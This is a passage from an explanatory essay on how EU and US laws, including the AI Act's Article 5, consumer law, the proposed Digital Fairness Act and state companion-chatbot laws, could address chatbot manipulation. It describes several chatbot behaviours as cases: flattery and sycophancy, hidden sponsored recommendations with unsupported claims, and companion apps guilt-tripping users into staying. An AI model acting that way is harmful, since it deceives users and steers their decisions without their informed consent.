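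The main objection is that users should be able to choose the kind of chatbot they want. Some people asked for a strict coach, while many of GPT-4o's defenders valued its warmth. In the friction study, participants often wanted to switch between questions and direct help, and one who already knew what to argue found the constant questions frustrating. A company that makes its chatbot more critical for everyone's good is also steering its users, possibly without asking them.

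This is a good argument for letting users choose a chatbot's tone and how much it leads, but a weaker one for letting the tone determine what the chatbot says about the facts or about who was at fault. A warm friend can still say that someone owes an apology. In practice, tone and content may be hard to separate. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

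Letting users choose between a warm and a neutral chatbot therefore gives them little control unless they know how else the two versions differ. A user who picks "warm" because she wants comfort after a quarrel has not asked to be told she was right. A company could measure how often each version sides with users who were in the wrong, and show the result next to the setting. Some people might still choose the version that agrees with them more.

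## Do laws against manipulation depend on what users notice?

A company could publish how often its chatbot sides with users who were in the wrong, but it has little commercial reason to unless a law requires it. Legislators can make companies disclose such facts, or they can forbid certain kinds of influence. Either approach may fail to protect people who never notice they are being steered, depending on what a regulator has to prove and how it learns of the problem.

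### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 5* lists the practices it prohibits, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Under Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
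2. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain these elements but are not binding. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes one of their examples of a subliminal technique, an image that flashes by in a video too quickly for viewers to register. A chatbot that only writes text can hardly do that, so cases about chatbots will mostly concern manipulative or deceptive techniques.

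Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but the article also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. If intent isn't required, the ban could cover flattery that a model learned in training, though a company would presumably argue that nobody flattered users on purpose.

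A user's awareness doesn't settle whether the ban applies either. *Recital 29*, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, also mentions people who are aware of a technique but can't resist it or are still deceived, although Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice. In this respect the Act is closer to Noggle's and Klenk's accounts of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues' account, which requires the influence to be hidden. Awareness can still matter as evidence, because a trick that a user saw through and ignored did not change her decision.

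### A hidden sponsor and a guilty goodbye

Suppose a European shop used the persuasive chatbot from the e-book experiment without telling customers about the sponsors. The first three elements would be fairly easy to establish, because the chatbot hid its goal, made unsupported claims about the sponsored books and clearly changed what readers chose. A regulator could not say which readers the chatbot had swayed, but the article also covers effects on a group.

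The case would probably fail on harm, because the books cost $10 at most. Recital 29 refers to sufficiently important damage to people's physical or psychological health or their finances. The same sales talk for an expensive loan could do that much damage. Article 5 also mentions harm to groups, so one could argue that small losses add up across millions of customers, but it is unclear how far a court would accept this. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money, which is broader than Article 5 because it leaves out the harm requirement.

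The shop could also cite Recital 29, under which common and legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. But this applies only to advertising that complies with other laws, and EU consumer law already restricts hidden advertising.

When a companion app answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", it is no defence that everyone can see the plea. But it is harder to show that the plea impaired an informed decision, because the user knows that she wanted to leave and that she is talking to a program. A regulator could reply that the chatbot's claim to need her is false, or that guilt can cloud her judgment as much as a lie can.

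Proving harm would again be the main obstacle. Even the most effective farewell tactic kept people in the chat for less than two minutes on average. Someone who hears such pleas every night for a year might suffer real psychological harm, but a regulator would have to separate the effect of the pleas from the effect of any loneliness that led the person to the app. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation, also has a harm requirement. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the AI Act imposes only minimal obligations on chatbots that stay below these thresholds.

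### Smaller harms under EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not require significant harm. It covers misleading statements and omissions as well as aggressive practices, before, during and after a purchase. In most cases, an authority has to show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken, but it doesn't have to show that any customer felt deceived.

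The shop's chatbot would probably fail this test. Hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation can be a misleading omission, and a difference of a few dollars is enough if it affects what people buy. The experiment would also help show how little an average consumer notices.

The guilty goodbye is a harder case, because a user who stays in a chat may not buy anything. The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make it easier. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They see this as clarifying how lawyers now interpret the current directive, so an authority could already try the argument under that directive.

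The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 5 would recognise that people can be made vulnerable by a misfortune grave enough to impair their judgment. That might cover a user who has just lost a parent, even if she is not in a group the law traditionally protects.

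The proposal also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 of them, including ten dark patterns such as presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Another, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, is repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user each time she says goodbye might fall under this ban. A regulator would then only have to show that the app did this, not that anyone was harmed.

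The leaked draft would also let adults switch off features that simulate a relationship to keep them talking. This would help someone who resents her companion's pleas, but it would do little for a user who hasn't noticed what these features are for, or who enjoys the relationship and sees no reason to look for the switch.

The proposal also covers AI agents that buy things for people. Dolejš reports that users would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts or none. A disclosure rule is meant to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents". These rules apply to software that can make legally effective decisions, so a chatbot that only recommends a book would probably not be covered.

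None of this is law yet. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, still described the Digital Fairness Act as a proposal on 1 December. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after the act enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

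The parts on "addictive design" are likely to be contested. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, argues that no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. This is a reasonable objection to the word "addictive", but it is less convincing as a defence of making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, because clinical evidence of addiction isn't needed to show that an app delayed people who had said they were leaving.

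On 17 September, the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The proposal covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only after months of use.

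### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choice. Under a test Congress enacted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither test requires intent to deceive or harm.

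The hidden sponsor fits the deception test well. A reasonable reader could take the chatbot's praise for an honest recommendation, and the sponsorship would matter to her. A "Sponsored" label would strengthen the shop's defence. But the label would have to correct the false impression, and the labels in the experiment did not clearly change what readers chose.

Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye fits the unfairness test less well, partly because users notice it. Most adults know that a program does not need them, and a company could argue that anyone who feels pressured can close the app. The test can cover small injuries to many people, but the injuries must be hard to avoid, which makes obvious pressure easier to defend.

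State laws on companion chatbots avoid some of these difficulties. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, imposes safety, disclosure and reporting duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins in July 2027. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. A company can fully meet this duty even if its chatbot begs users not to end the conversation. As Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, individuals can sue under the law, so they do not have to wait for a regulator.

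New York's first AI companion law, from 2025, also relies on disclosure. Pluribus News reports that platforms must regularly remind users that they are not communicating with a human, and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

New York's newer law, S9051B, forbids chatbots from talking to anyone under 18 in certain ways. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 categories of banned features. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the banned features in the bill sent to the governor included flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, and suggestions that the AI is human.

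A companion chatbot that told a 15-year-old "I need you!" would therefore probably break the law whether or not she noticed the pressure, kept chatting or came to harm. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would in effect keep minors away from useful tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Companies may find it easier to exclude teenagers than to guarantee that a model never flatters them. The law does not protect adults, who made up nearly all the participants in the experiments on steering.

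### What a regulator would have to prove

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main approach | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies since February 2025 | Forbids harmful manipulation | The technique, its effect or aim, and significant harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Applies | Forbids unfair practices | A likely effect on the average consumer's decision |
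| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Forbids techniques; adds disclosures and switches | For blacklisted practices, only that they occurred |
| FTC tests | Apply | Forbid deception and unfairness | A misleading impression that matters, or an injury that is hard to avoid |
| California SB 243 | Applies, except annual reporting | Requires disclosure and safety measures | A missing notice or safety measure |
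| New York S9051B | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Forbids listed features for minors | A banned reply to a user under 18 |

Disclosure rules are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can open the app and check whether the notice appears, without knowing how it affects users. Complying is also cheap, and companies don't have to give up features that some users want. Disclosure also respects people's choices, because an adult who knows what a companion is designed to do may still prefer it to one that doesn't try to stop her from leaving.

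Critics of relying on disclosure say it gives users a job they are badly placed to do. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the Digital Fairness Act still leaves users with too much responsibility. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner. The experiments on labels support these worries. General warnings lowered trust more clearly than they reduced influence, and reminders that a chatbot is not human neither lowered trust nor reduced influence.

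The notices that California and New York require don't reveal a chatbot's exact goal and instructions, although disclosing these worked much better. A law could require this disclosure, but companies would probably object that competitors could copy their instructions.

Enforcing a ban on particular replies requires different evidence. Inspectors could test for replies that make users feel guilty about leaving by repeating the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and his colleagues. Flattery is harder to test for, because inspectors must decide how much praise a user's question deserved. Secret sponsorship may be impossible to detect from a single conversation. Inspectors would need the chatbot's instructions and the company's payment records, or enough test conversations to show that one brand comes up too often.

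Where the law also requires an effect on users' decisions, the best evidence comes from comparing the decisions of people who received different replies. Companies that test several versions of a chatbot may already have this data, so a regulator with the power to demand it would not need to rely on users' memories.

New York's new law sets up a public website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Parents may use it to report a chatbot that begged their child to stay, but probably not one whose praise the child enjoyed. Complaints will therefore overrepresent the kind of manipulation that people notice, and a law that bans both kinds equally can still be enforced mostly against that one.

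### Enforcement so far

Several prominent cases against chatbot companies are mainly about issues other than manipulation. Mills reports that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly over inadequate age checks, and that companion platforms settled five lawsuits over deaths. There has also been a complaint to the FTC, but a complaint is not a finding that a company broke the law.

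In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that a short-video platform's addictive design features broke the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. 东方财富网 reports that the features included endless scrolling and autoplay. An inspector can find such features much more easily than a slanted sentence.

In the most relevant American case, eight states sued OpenAI in October. According to Levy, they allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. No court in these cases has yet ruled that a chatbot's way of talking was unlawful manipulation. If the states' case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the states could ask for OpenAI's own tests of how its models influence people, which no user could have put in a complaint.
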